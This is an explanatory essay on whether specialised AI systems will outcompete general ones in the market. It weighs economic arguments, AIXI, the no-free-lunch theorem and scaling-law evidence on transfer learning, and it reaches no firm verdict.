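# Will specialised AI systems outcompete general ones? The efficiency arguments and the evidence

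## What would it mean for specialised AI to outcompete general AI?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems do one task, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein. Others, such as the models behind chatbots, write, translate, program and answer questions on almost any subject. People have long disagreed over which kind will prevail. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, took the most uncompromising position. In a blog essay of about 2011, he wrote that even if a general intelligence could exist, specialised machines would "soundly beat it in the marketplace". He based this mainly on the division of labour in modern economies.

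The essay's date is approximate. A comment on it links to a December 2010 magazine article as recent work, and Wei Dai's *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012) quotes from the same comments. In those comments, Szabo went further than in the essay. He expected specialised software to be doing nearly all the world's intellectual work by the time anyone built a general AI, so the general AI would be uncompetitive in both war and trade. A commenter on Dai's post doubted that development would be "all narrow AI, all the time", given how much economic value human generality has.

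*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) has since revived the argument. It claims that specialised systems will outperform any system that tries both to predict how proteins fold and to fold laundry. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, is a co-author. Whether the paper and Szabo are right depends a good deal on what "general", "specialised" and "beat" mean, because the same facts can support either side when these terms are defined loosely.

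### Generality as a matter of degree

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who worked on long-run AI questions at Oxford, said in a July 2020 podcast interview that generality is "more of a variable than binary" (Future of Humanity Institute transcript, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). A chess engine is at the narrow end of the range, since it takes a board position and returns a move. AlphaFold, a protein-structure model from Google DeepMind, is almost as narrow. It takes a protein's chemical sequence and returns a three-dimensional shape, although biologists use those shapes in many ways. A coding model is much more general because it can write programs as different as a game, a tax calculator and a database, and most coding models can also explain their output in ordinary prose. A frontier chat model, which is one of the most capable general models available at a given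 time, is towards the broad end.

Nothing is fully general, and Goldfeder and colleagues point out that this includes people. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, plays badly compared with ordinary chess software. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains never have enough of any of these. The disagreement matters less for competition than it seems to, because buyers choose among systems that are more or less general, and a system can displace many narrower ones without being able to do everything.

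A general system is one that does many unrelated tasks without anyone rebuilding it for each. A specialised (or narrow) system is one that its makers built or adapted for one task or a small family of tasks. The condition about rebuilding matters because Goldfeder and colleagues separate AI that can *do* many tasks out of the box from AI that can *learn* many tasks. They recommend a goal of the second kind, measured by how fast a system acquires new skills. An engineer who counted all the skills that one such system could pick up might well call it general, so the two sides differ partly in vocabulary.

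A system's breadth in training can also differ from its breadth in use. A bank may take a frontier chat model, which learned from text on many subjects, and let customers ask it only about mortgages.

The reverse happens too. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a set of robot-control models, each of which learned only a subset of 100 tasks. A fixed table assigns every task to one model, so the set covers all 100 although each member is narrow. It succeeded in 40.6% of attempts, against 27.2% for a single model that had learned all the tasks. (The gain is not a clean measure of specialisation, because the researchers also picked the best saved versions of the models and adjusted how they ran.)

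Such a set could be counted as one general system or as a team of specialists. A similar ambiguity arises inside many large models, which route each input through only some of their parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues count this as specialisation within an apparently general system. But if internal routing counts as evidence for specialists, hardly any large model could count against them. The comparison is more useful if it ignores how a model routes its inputs. A model whose parts developers train together and offer as a single product is a general system if it does many unrelated tasks. Models that engineers train separately and connect afterwards are a suite of specialists.

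### The three candidates

A modern AI model is a fixed calculation that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. Inference means running the trained model to get answers. The parameters no longer change, but each answer requires more computation. Developers therefore pay for most of the training in advance and for inference each time someone uses the model. All else equal, a model with more parameters costs more to train and to run.

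Developers commonly turn an existing model into a specialist in one of two ways. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on data for a particular task. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model usually loses some of the larger one's range, but it can keep much of the skill its developers care about, and it costs less to run.

Suppose a hospital wants short summaries of its discharge letters. It could use a general system by sending each letter to a frontier model with an instruction in plain English. It could build a separately trained specialist, like a chess engine or AlphaFold, by hiring engineers to design a summarising model, collect letters and train the model from scratch. Or it could make a derived specialist by fine-tuning a general model on a few thousand good summaries, perhaps distilling the result into a model small enough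 to run on the hospital's own machines.

*DBES* (2026), a paper about measuring specialisation inside large models, calls deriving a specialist model from a general one the "general-then-specialized" pathway and says it is often chosen for practical applications. The reasons it lists include faster inference, lower hardware requirements and easier compliance with an industry's rules on data and auditing.

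Specialised systems derived from general models make Szabo's prediction hard to judge. He was writing before anyone could fine-tune a capable general language model, and the specialised machines he described grew out of separate efforts, each with its own methods. If a hospital replaces a general model with a summariser fine-tuned from it, the specialised system has outcompeted the general one there, but it could not have existed unless somebody had first paid to train the general model.

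### Winning resources, and winning in other ways

Szabo's claim was about the marketplace, which allocates scarce resources. The ones that matter most for AI are capital, skilled engineers and computing power. Specialised and general systems compete for these resources because a chip being used for a protein model cannot be used for a chatbot at the same time.

Specialised systems outcompete general ones for *capital* when investors and firms that could fund either kind put most of their money into building and running specialised systems, and keep doing so. They win the competition for *engineers* when most people with the relevant skills work on specialised systems because employers there can offer more. Competition for *computing power* is measured in chip time, with training and inference added together. The cost of training a parent model counts towards the general side, and the cost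 of adapting and running a specialist derived from it counts towards the derived specialist, so that the same spending isn't counted twice.

Specialised AI could outcompete general AI by being better at a task, cheaper per task or more widely used, and a system can lead on one of these measures without leading on the others. In a related distinction, *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) separates eight senses in which a language model could "replace" a specialised one, including functional, statistical, computational and practical replacement. A language model that matches a specialised model's accuracy may still need more data to do so, cost more to run or be harder to deploy.

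*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) tries to fold quality and cost into one number. It proposes choosing the model M with the highest value of

P(M) / (E(M) + λC(M))

where P is performance within the domain, E is the energy the model consumes over its lifetime, C is its economic cost, and λ is a weight that reflects the constraints of deployment. Take a specialist that scores 90 with a combined cost of 1, and a general model that scores 95 with a combined cost of 20. The specialist wins easily, 90 to 4.75, although it is the worse performer. But a poor model that scores 30 at a cost of 0.1 would reach 300 and beat them both. The formula only makes sense alongside a minimum standard, which the paper supplies in words when it asks for expert-level performance in the domain. It also gives no credit for anything a model can do outside that domain, and so leaves out what a buyer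 of generality is paying for.

Which system outcompetes the other can depend on the measure, as an invented example shows. A company has ten million invoices to read each month. A specialised model reads them more accurately than a frontier model would, at a tenth of a cent each, or $10,000 a month. The company also gives a frontier model 200,000 assorted jobs a month (contracts, letters, bits of software) at a dollar each, or $200,000 a month. The specialised model is more accurate and cheaper at its task and handles 98% of all the jobs, but the general model receives about 95% of the spending.

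Evidence that specialists are efficient is not enough to show that they will attract most of the resources. The less a specialist costs to run, the smaller its share of spending and chips may be, unless the lower cost brings in a great deal of new work.

### The cost test

In the Future of Humanity Institute interview, Garfinkel described a future in which very general systems never become important, a possibility he credited to his colleague Eric Drexler. He observed that specialised systems often outperform general ones, and that it is often easier to make a separate system for each of two tasks than a single system that does both well. At the time, for example, it was easier to build separate programs that each played one Atari video game well than one program that played all of them well. He added that cells in larger organisms and workers in more complex economies also tend to specialise,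 and he suggested that the best level of generality for AI might not be very high.

A forum post that quoted this remark later in 2020 turned it into a test. Take a set of tasks and a required level of competence on each. Society could meet the requirement with a suite of narrow systems or with one general system, and it will tend to adopt whichever is cheaper to develop and use. In symbols, let G be the cost of developing the general system and g its cost per use on a given task. For each task let F be the cost of developing a specialist, u the specialist's cost per use, and n the number of uses. The general system passes the test when

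G + Σ(n × g) < Σ(F + n × u)

with the sums running over all the tasks. The post had GPT-3 in mind, OpenAI's language model of 2020, which could do many language tasks passably although its training consisted only of predicting the next piece of text. One could in principle compare what GPT-3 cost with what the best specialised systems for the same tasks had cost between them. The post also counted ease of use in GPT-3's favour, since a user could describe a new task in plain English, and Garfinkel replied with some further considerations on the side of generality.

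The test is much more precise than Szabo's prediction, and it considers whole collections of tasks instead of single ones. A specialist may be cheaper for every common task while the general system is still cheaper for the collection, if there are enough rare tasks that would each need their own specialist. Equal competence is a demanding condition, however, and the test doesn't apply where only one kind of system can reach the required standard. Buyers also respond to prices, which can stay below cost for years if investors cover the difference.

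The third total in the comparison, for derived specialists, is G plus the cost of adapting the model to each task and running the adapted versions. If somebody has already trained the general model for other reasons, a newcomer pays only for access to it and avoids much of G.

### Four possible outcomes

Specialised systems might win outright, as Szabo expected. Most money, talent and chip time would then go to systems built separately for each task, and general models would survive only as curiosities or in small niches. General systems might win instead. Garfinkel sketched one way this could happen, called "smooth expansion", in which individual systems do a wider range of tasks each year until some can do everything a person can.

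A lasting mix is also possible, and Garfinkel thought the most likely future was perhaps some hard-to-describe combination of systems at many levels of generality. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a small example, a simulated market in which AI agents bid for control of financial research tasks. The experimenters added an agent with all four of the available tools, expecting that it might take over, but agents with fewer tools kept winning auctions. The paper attributes this to the generalist having to spread its limited instructions over too many requirements. However, tools and instructions are easy to change, and the result provides little evidence about whether narrow *training* would be worthwhile. A mix could also involve what *The Illusion of Replacement* calls orchestration, where a general model chooses and directs specialised ones that still do the specialised computing.

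Finally, specialists might make up most of the systems in use but still be derived from a handful of expensive general models. General models could also be derived from specialists. For its robots, *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* suggests either adding several small specialised components to a shared general core, or distilling the separate specialists back into a single model.

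## Why might specialised systems be more efficient?

Szabo's prediction that specialised machines would win in the marketplace draws on both economics and computer science. He never set the argument out formally, but his essay, his comments beneath it and some replies from 2012 suggest roughly these steps:

1. The division of labour makes an economy more productive, and it deepens as markets grow.
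2. Computers have taken over intellectual work one narrow operation at a time, and they will continue to do so.
3. A learner that assumes nothing about its surroundings needs vastly more computation than one that starts with knowledge of a particular domain.
4. Specialised software will therefore be so far ahead by the time anybody builds a general AI that the general AI won't be able to compete.

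The replies come from *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, a 2012 discussion on the forum LessWrong, where Szabo posted as nickLW. He sounded less sure there than in the essay, which had said the contest would not even be close. When a participant asked how confident he was, he said that the evidence for his view far outweighed the evidence that general AI would matter, but that he was far from highly confident.

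Szabo supported the claim about narrow operations with a short history of computing. Machines took over arithmetic, then true-or-false logic, then accounting and linear algebra on the mainframes of the 1950s and 1960s, then typesetting. Each of these grew exponentially for a time, while intelligence in general did not. This describes computing up to 2011 well, but it fits the years since then less well, because chat models now translate, summarise and program without anyone having implemented those abilities separately. That exception is large enough that the history can't establish much by itself, so the argument depends mainly on its steps about economics and computation.

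### What the division of labour does for people and for machines

The economic argument goes back to Adam Smith, who described a pin factory that split its work into eighteen operations. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, attribute the productivity gain to simpler tasks, less idle time and more control over the pace of work. They also repeat Smith's qualification that splitting the work further pays only if the market is large enough to absorb the extra output.

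For AI, this means that narrow systems should appear first for common and valuable tasks. Demand for reading millions of chest X-rays a year can cover the cost of developing a model for that task alone, but a few dozen requests a year to decipher one botanist's handwriting cannot. Szabo expected software markets to grow so large that this limit would hardly matter, and wrote of "quadrillions" of kinds of specialised program.

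People resist extreme specialisation for reasons that don't apply to machines. El-Mhamdi and colleagues review research which found that extreme specialisation bores workers, damages their mental health and makes their work feel meaningless, all of which can make them worse at the job. Algorithms don't get bored, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues hold that they are not moral patients (beings to whom others owe moral duties), so it isn't wrong to a program to give it the same narrow task for ever. Engineers could therefore specialise machines far beyond the point where a person would find the job intolerable.

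That removes an objection to specialising machines but doesn't supply a reason to do it, and some of the reasons for specialising people don't apply to machines. A surgeon who wants to practise law has to give up years of surgery, and can't be in the operating theatre and the courtroom at once. A firm that has trained one model to do both kinds of work can run a copy in each place. A model with more skills may still need more parameters and so cost more per answer, but that is a very different drawback from the years a person gives up for a second career.

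El-Mhamdi and colleagues also appeal to the economist David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which explains why two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. By the same reasoning, a weaker system could still be useful to a stronger one. Suppose that in an hour a general model on one chip can either draft 20 contracts or read 1,000 invoices, while an older invoice reader on another chip can read 800 invoices but can't draft contracts. The owner of both chips benefits from leaving the invoices to the older model, and gets 20 contracts and 800 invoices an hour.

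The argument from comparative advantage holds only if the second chip can't run the general model. If it can, the owner can run two copies and get 20 contracts and 1,000 invoices. Portugal couldn't replace England with a second Portugal, but software owners can often replace a specialised model with a second copy of the general one. Comparative advantage is therefore a better reason to keep using old chips than to keep using specialised models.

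A sounder argument, drawn from engineering, is that narrow systems are easier to check. Programmers divide large systems into modules with narrow, well-defined jobs so that they can test, replace and secure each one separately. SHA-256 is a function that only turns files into short fingerprints, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues say this narrowness has let researchers study it thoroughly for decades. For a buyer who needs to know exactly what a system will do, a specialised system may be cheaper once the cost of checking is included.

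Firms also have reasons to combine activities. Contracts between separate suppliers can be hard to write, dealing with many suppliers is costly, and some products are worth more together. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge all of this, but reply that integration concentrates market power and exposes many customers to a single failure, citing a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's cloud. These may be good reasons for governments or cautious customers to want specialised systems, but they don't show that such systems cost less to produce.

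### A lead that pays for itself

The division of labour could also cause a specialist's lead to grow. Suppose a company sells a model that reads X-rays. The task is profitable, so investors fund the company, which spends the money on engineers who work only on X-rays, millions of labelled images, and perhaps chips designed for this one calculation. The model becomes more accurate and cheaper to run, more hospitals buy it, and the extra revenue pays for further improvements. A general model for which X-rays are one use among thousands gets little of this investment and falls further behind.

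Goldfeder and colleagues argue that competition favours specialised systems, because buyers will pass over models that are too costly, unreliable or inaccurate in the domains that matter and choose models that suit those domains better. They also expect a system that concentrates on one task to gain more from progress in AI than one that must spread its capacity and computing power over unrelated tasks.

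Both points could favour either narrow or broad systems, depending on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose 1,000 tasks each bring in $100 million a year. In each market, a specialist takes 95% of sales and the same general model takes the other 5%, and every company reinvests a fifth of its revenue. Each specialist then has $19 million a year to spend on its task. The general model's owner earns only $5 million from each task but $5 billion in total, so it has $1 billion a year to spend.

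Divided evenly, the billion gives each task $1 million, and the specialists pull away. But an improvement to a shared model can help many tasks at once. If each task gets the benefit of just 2% of the spending, that is worth $20 million, and the general model improves faster than every specialist despite being a minor player in all 1,000 markets. The loop can therefore run for either kind of system. Which one it favours depends on transfer, and on how soon extra money stops buying much improvement on a single task. (Where investors have actually put their money is a separate question.)

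### The cost of assuming nothing

Szabo used AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, for the computational half of his argument. AIXI interacts with an environment in turns, each time taking an action and then receiving an observation and a numerical reward. Its only built-in assumption about the environment is that some computer program produces it.

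AIXI considers every program that could have produced all the observations and rewards so far. It gives a program q of length ℓ(q) bits the weight 2^−ℓ(q), so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. This is a precise form of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simple explanations. AIXI then follows the plan π with the highest value of

Σ 2^−ℓ(q) × R(q, π)

where the sum runs over all those programs, and R(q, π) is the total reward that the plan would earn if q were the true one. After the next observation it discards the programs that got it wrong, and repeats the calculation.

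No computer can carry this out, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will finish. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for up to t steps. It needs on the order of t × 2^l steps for every decision, and at 100 bits, 2^l is already about 10^30. Szabo argued that a specialist avoids most of this search. Each bit of prior knowledge halves the search, so if an engineer's knowledge of the domain settles 80 of the 100 bits, about a million possibilities remain, which a laptop could work through.

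A commenter on the essay objected that AIXI would specialise itself as it ruled out environments, and that the exponent depends on the length of the environment's shortest description, which may be short even if the environment is large. Szabo replied that any new general learner would enter a world where people and programs had already found efficient methods for a huge range of special conditions. It would see only a tiny part of that world and learn slowly even about that part. At best, he argued, it would become one of very many specialised programs.

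Szabo was right about AIXI, but that doesn't make him right about general systems, because a system can be both broad and well informed. A frontier model has learned a great deal about law, chemistry and programming before anyone asks it a question. The exponential efficiency gain comes from having relevant knowledge, and the calculation is the same whether the system knows one domain or a thousand. The AIXI argument compares knowledge with ignorance. To extend it to a comparison of narrow and broad systems, Szabo would need to show that a system can't hold knowledge of many domains without using unreasonable resources.

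Szabo came close to conceding this when the same commenter pointed out that people are general and inefficient, yet can use specialised tools. He answered that humans are themselves collections of special-purpose learning techniques, much more general than their tools but far from the general AI he was criticising. By that definition, a chat model might not be a general AI either, and his argument would not apply to it.

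### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues rely instead on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for search and optimisation in 1997. Under this theorem, no search method does better than any other when performance is averaged over every possible problem. Wolpert's 1996 version, for learning from examples, is easier to illustrate.

Suppose every day is either dry or wet, and forecasters see the weather on Monday and Tuesday and have to predict Wednesday's. Anna always predicts that Wednesday will be the same as Tuesday, and Ben always predicts the opposite. There are eight possible three-day records. If Monday and Tuesday were both dry, only dry-dry-dry and dry-dry-wet remain, and Anna is right about one of them and Ben about the other. The same is true for every other pair of opening days, so Anna and Ben are each right about four of the eight records.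 Anyone else who follows a fixed rule is also right about four.

The result depends on counting all eight records equally. Suppose the weather never changes more than once in three days. That rules out dry-wet-dry and wet-dry-wet, leaving six records, of which Anna gets four right and Ben two. Anna does better because her rule happens to suit weather that tends to persist, not because she has become cleverer.

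Researchers call built-in assumptions of this kind inductive biases, and the theorem implies that any learner that beats chance must have some. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that an algorithm wins by fitting its target problem well, and that nobody can build a general intelligence if the definition covers everything computable. They also put the second conclusion in terms of energy. If a system spreads energy E evenly over N tasks, each task gets E/N, which approaches zero as N goes to infinity, so a system that concentrates on a finite set of tasks should do better.

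The energy argument holds for an infinite number of tasks, but the systems people are trying to sell only need to do a finite number. For the few thousand kinds of task that people pay for, E/N would be the right share only if nothing learned on one task helped with another. The theorem also applies to specialised systems. Averaged over all possible problems, even a protein-folding program does no better than chance. It does well in practice because proteins have regularities, so how well general systems can do depends on whether the problems people care about have regularities in common.

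Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that they do. They measure regularity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. A million repetitions of "01" have a very short program, but a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than a list of the results. The proportion of strings that can be shortened by k or more bits is at most 2^(1−k), so fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits. If every dataset were equally likely, nearly all of them would be noise, with nothing for a learner to find.

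Real data are very different. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the correct answers in several tables of data and two standard image collections. For most of these datasets, the compressed answers were far shorter than a direct listing. They then trained networks designed for recognising images on tables of data such as advertising clicks and airline delays, treating each number as a pixel. The networks still learned, even though the tables had no spatial structure.

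The researchers could also prove limits on how badly such networks would do on new data. In a simple form, the limit is

error on new data ≤ error in training + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is the complexity of the learned rule in bits, n is the number of examples, and δ is the small probability that the limit fails. With 100,000 examples and δ at 5%, a rule of 1,000 bits can do at most about 6 percentage points worse on new data than in training. For a rule of 100,000 bits the figure is 59 points, which is useless. The formula doesn't depend on what the data are about, so a learner with a preference for simple rules can do well on any subject where simple rules work. GPT-3 showed this preference when Goldblum and colleagues tested it on number sequences, its larger versions showed it more strongly, and even language models with random, untrained parameters had it.

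This is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks the theorem requires a separately designed learning method for every subject. It's a weaker answer to Goldfeder and colleagues, because each dataset in the experiments with tables got its own trained network, so one method produced a set of specialists. They can accept that result. They say they agree with Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that methods which scale with computing power tend to beat methods built on knowledge of a subject. They expect engineers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, but they think the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

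El-Mhamdi and colleagues mention Stein's paradox, a statistical result that points the other way. Estimating three or more unrelated quantities together from noisy measurements gives a lower expected total error than estimating each by itself. Suppose the measurements are 2, 1 and 2, each with a noise variance of 1. The usual joint method multiplies each of them by 1 − 1/(2² + 1² + 2²), or 8/9, which gives about 1.8, 0.9 and 1.8. This works because noise tends to push a group of measurements away from zero, so pulling them back a little helps on average, even if one is a temperature and another is the price of wheat.

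El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that a joint estimate may take much more computation, and that pooling data makes it easier to expose private information or slip in false examples. Another limit seems at least as important for competition between AI systems. The paradox guarantees only a lower total squared error, so the estimate of any one quantity can still get worse. A buyer who cares only about the price of wheat may be better off with a specialised system.

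### General and universal intelligence

Hassabis's complaint that LeCun confuses general with universal intelligence applies to both of these technical arguments. Shane Legg and Hutter defined universal intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI has the highest possible score on this measure by construction. The enormous amount of computation AIXI requires and the no-free-lunch theorem are serious obstacles to building anything that approaches universal intelligence.

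Hassabis was defending only the ability, in principle, to learn anything computable. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, he also granted that any practical, finite system needs some specialisation around what it is learning. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that they aren't confusing the two ideas, because people have neither kind of intelligence. They argue that a brain can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions, and that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

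That may well be true, but the fraction that people can handle includes nearly every paid job. Both sides accept that finite systems must specialise to some extent. They disagree, at least where markets are concerned, about how many useful tasks one system can cover before it becomes inefficient, and none of the theorems specifies that number.

### Trade-offs in animals and machines

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly made an engineering argument for specialisation. "You cannot optimize every dimension", he wrote, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialised one. He compared general minds to Swiss army knives. Various machines outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person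 does. Animals can also be specialised, as with squirrels, which can remember for years where they left several thousand acorns but are not very capable at most other mental tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues find trade-offs in ecology as well. A generalist organism has traits that suit several environments, but never the ideal combination for any of them, and natural selection tends to favour organisms that closely fit their local conditions.

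Kelly's maxim holds for systems that are already as good as their designers can make them. If two models have the same budget and neither wastes any of it, the one with fewer tasks should do each task at least as well. But real competitors rarely have equal budgets, and few are close to as good as they could be. A general product can also win customers despite being worse at each function. Phones took most of the market for pocket cameras while their pictures were still worse, because people were carrying phones anyway.

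The blogger Kaura replied to Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Kaura accepted that nobody can optimise everything, but argued that the limits on human thinking mostly come from biology. A bigger brain uses more energy, produces more heat and is harder to fit through the birth canal. Smaller neurons would allow denser wiring, but neurons are already close to the size at which random misfiring becomes a serious problem. Evolution also selected people for having children and getting along in groups, which aren't the skills that large technical projects need most. A machine has none of these particular constraints, so it may be able to improve a lot in many directions before it meets trade-offs of its own.

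Kaura also disputed that mental abilities generally come at each other's expense, because among most people, those who are good at one kind of thinking are more likely to be good at others. But Kaura's own reasoning was that the limits of brains needn't apply to computers. The same is true of correlations found in brains, so this evidence should carry little weight for machines.

The ecological comparison also has a problem, because the most successful large animal, the human, is a generalist. Kaura's example was the tardigrade, a microscopic creature that can survive conditions that would kill any person. But people can remove all the tardigrades from a square kilometre if they want to, and tardigrades can't do the same to people. Natural selection rewards close fit to local conditions as long as those conditions are stable. When they change quickly, or when a species can change them itself,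 adaptability may be worth more.

People currently combine the outputs of specialised systems and decide what to do with them. Kaura's last argument is that once a general system can do this better than people can, specialised systems are no longer effective competitors to it. The argument doesn't require the general system to be better than any specialised system at its own task.

### Why weren't all the niches taken?

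Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, raised what may be the most damaging objection in the 2012 LessWrong discussion. He asked why human beings exist if specialisation is so efficient, since organisms with narrower intelligence should already have filled every niche that people now occupy. Dai suggested that a specialised algorithm may well beat a general one where it exists, but that very often it doesn't exist, because inventing it is hard for both engineers and evolution.

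Dai argued that people still do many jobs because they aren't very good at inventing algorithms, and many useful ones remain undiscovered. He thought this could still be true when somebody builds an AI smarter than a human, such as a software copy of the mathematician John von Neumann running at ten times human speed. Such a system would compete for a lot of work that no specialised program could yet do.

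Szabo replied that there was vast evidence from economics and computer science for the benefits of specialisation, and only imagination on the other side. Dai complained that this didn't answer him. His complaint was reasonable, because evidence that existing specialists outperform general methods doesn't show how many specialists are missing. Another participant observed that the human economy is itself a general-purpose system that produced and contains every specialised algorithm so far.

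The evolutionary evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks. An animal has to find food, avoid predators and raise its young with a single brain, so generality is worth more to it than to a firm that can buy each service separately. On the other hand, people live in economies with an extreme division of labour, and they still start with much the same brain. A surgeon and a lawyer share a long general education before they train for different professions. Their training is much more like deriving a specialist from a general model than like building Szabo's separate programs.

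In the cost test that Garfinkel's remark inspired, Dai's objection concerns F, the cost of developing a specialist for one task. Szabo's evidence was mostly about u, the cost of using a specialist that already exists. If nobody knows how to build the specialist, F is effectively infinite, however low u would be. Dai added that a general AI could itself lower F by inventing specialised algorithms or choosing among existing ones, though Szabo regarded choosing well as just another specialty.

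## What does a model gain from learning many tasks at once?

Machine learning partly answers Dai's objection that most specialised algorithms don't exist yet. Engineers no longer have to invent an algorithm for every task, because a neural network can learn one from examples. But someone still has to find those examples, and most tasks have few.

Garfinkel made this point in his reply to the forum post about GPT-3. If there were a trillion Shakespearean sonnets, he suggested, the best way to build a sonnet writer would be to train it only on sonnets. Because Shakespeare left just 154, it is useful to train a model on all kinds of English text first and then fine-tune it on the sonnets.

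This works because most of what a model needs to write sonnets isn't specific to sonnets. It needs a vocabulary, English grammar, some idea of which words rhyme, and common associations such as roses with love. It can learn all of this from novels, newspapers and song lyrics, and then needs the sonnets only for the rest, such as the fourteen-line form and Shakespeare's typical phrasing. Improvement on one task from training on others is called transfer, and it happens when the tasks share structure that the model can learn from any of them.

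Without transfer from other tasks, a small set of examples limits how complex the model can be, as well as its training. Engadget's *Researchers teach a computer to compose sonnets like Shakespeare* (2018) covers a network that learned from about 2,600 sonnets. One of its developers said they couldn't make the network too complex because it would memorise the poems. This failure is called overfitting, and it means the model does very well on its training examples but badly on anything new.

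Translation is a more practical case, since some languages have few translated sentences to learn from. *GShard* (2020), a paper on very large translation models, describes gains for these languages when one model learns many languages together. Translation quality tends to fall for languages with plenty of text, because they share the model's capacity with all the others. *GShard* adds capacity by dividing parts of the network into many "experts" and sending each piece of text to at most two of them.

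Garfinkel also pointed out that his argument is consistent with using general systems in training and narrow ones in deployment. Scarce data is a reason to want a general model at some stage, but the system that writes the sonnets could be a specialist derived from that model.

### How much data is transfer worth?

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured transfer in units of data. They trained language models of many sizes to predict code in the programming language Python. Some models saw only Python. Others began with a large body of English text, a stage known as pre-training, and the researchers then fine-tuned them on Python. For each fine-tuned model, they worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well without the English. They called this the effective data transferred, D_T, and when Python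 was scarce it closely followed the formula

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. (Formulas of this kind, fitted to many training runs, are called scaling laws.) For transfer from English to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters trained on 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel, the formula gives 19,000 × 9.68 × 774, or about 142 million characters. The English text was therefore worth roughly 475 times as much Python as the model was trained on. The paper's chart shows a figure of about 1,000 times for this case, so the formula is only a rough guide to any one model.

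The exponent α is well below 1, so the benefit shrinks relative to the amount of task data as that data grows. With ten times as much Python, D_T rises by only about half, and the multiplier falls from 475 to 72. This is plausibly because Python code contains English comments and names, which a model trained on English can already handle. A model that starts from nothing will also learn to handle them if it is trained on enough Python. The rest of what the model has to learn is specific to Python, and English text can't help much with it.

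More closely related data helps more. When half of the pre-training data was code in other programming languages, the same calculation gave about 546 million characters, nearly four times the figure for English alone.

Hernandez and colleagues tested only Python, and they didn't know whether other pairs of subjects would follow a similar law. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on five kinds of data. He described its error L by

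L = (A × p^−a + G) × f^−b + E

where p is the amount of pre-training, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the error that no model could remove. A, a and b are fitted constants. As p grows without limit, the first term in the brackets disappears but G doesn't. Barnett calls G the transfer gap, because it represents what even unlimited pre-training would leave for the task data to teach.

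The gap was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers but 2.57 for biographies of people in an invented universe. With unlimited pre-training and 1,000 fine-tuning examples, the formula leaves about 0.11 of avoidable error on the mathematics and 1.10 on the biographies. No amount of ordinary text contains the facts of an invented universe. The same may be true of the facts in a company's private records, which would give the company an advantage that the developer of a general model can't easily remove. However, stranger data don't always produce a larger gap. It was only 0.55 for the genome of a house cat, and Barnett thinks this is because the genome contained little that the model could learn.

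Grangier, Katharopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Need a Small Specialized Language Model?*, show most clearly how the benefit shrinks. They trained models on nine subjects, including law, medical abstracts and film subtitles, with different amounts of text for each. The amounts are in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a million tokens is about ten books. The scores are perplexities, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

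| Text on the subject | Small model, no pre-training | Small model, pre-trained | Larger model, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 227.1 | 18.2 | 14.4 |
| 8 million tokens | 45.6 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| 64 million tokens | 17.6 | 12.0 | 10.0 |

The small model has 126 million parameters and the larger one 771 million. Pre-training cut the small model's perplexity by a factor of more than 12 when it had 1 million tokens of text on the subject to learn from, but by a factor of about 1.5 when it had 64 million. Without fine-tuning, the pre-trained small model had a perplexity of 33.0, so fine-tuning on even ten books on the subject made a general model much better at it.

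Pre-training can hurt performance when there is enough task data. The smallest models that Hernandez and colleagues tested, with about a million parameters, did better on large Python datasets when trained from scratch. The researchers called this effect "ossification", as though the earlier training had set the parameters too firmly, but acknowledged that better tuning might have prevented it.

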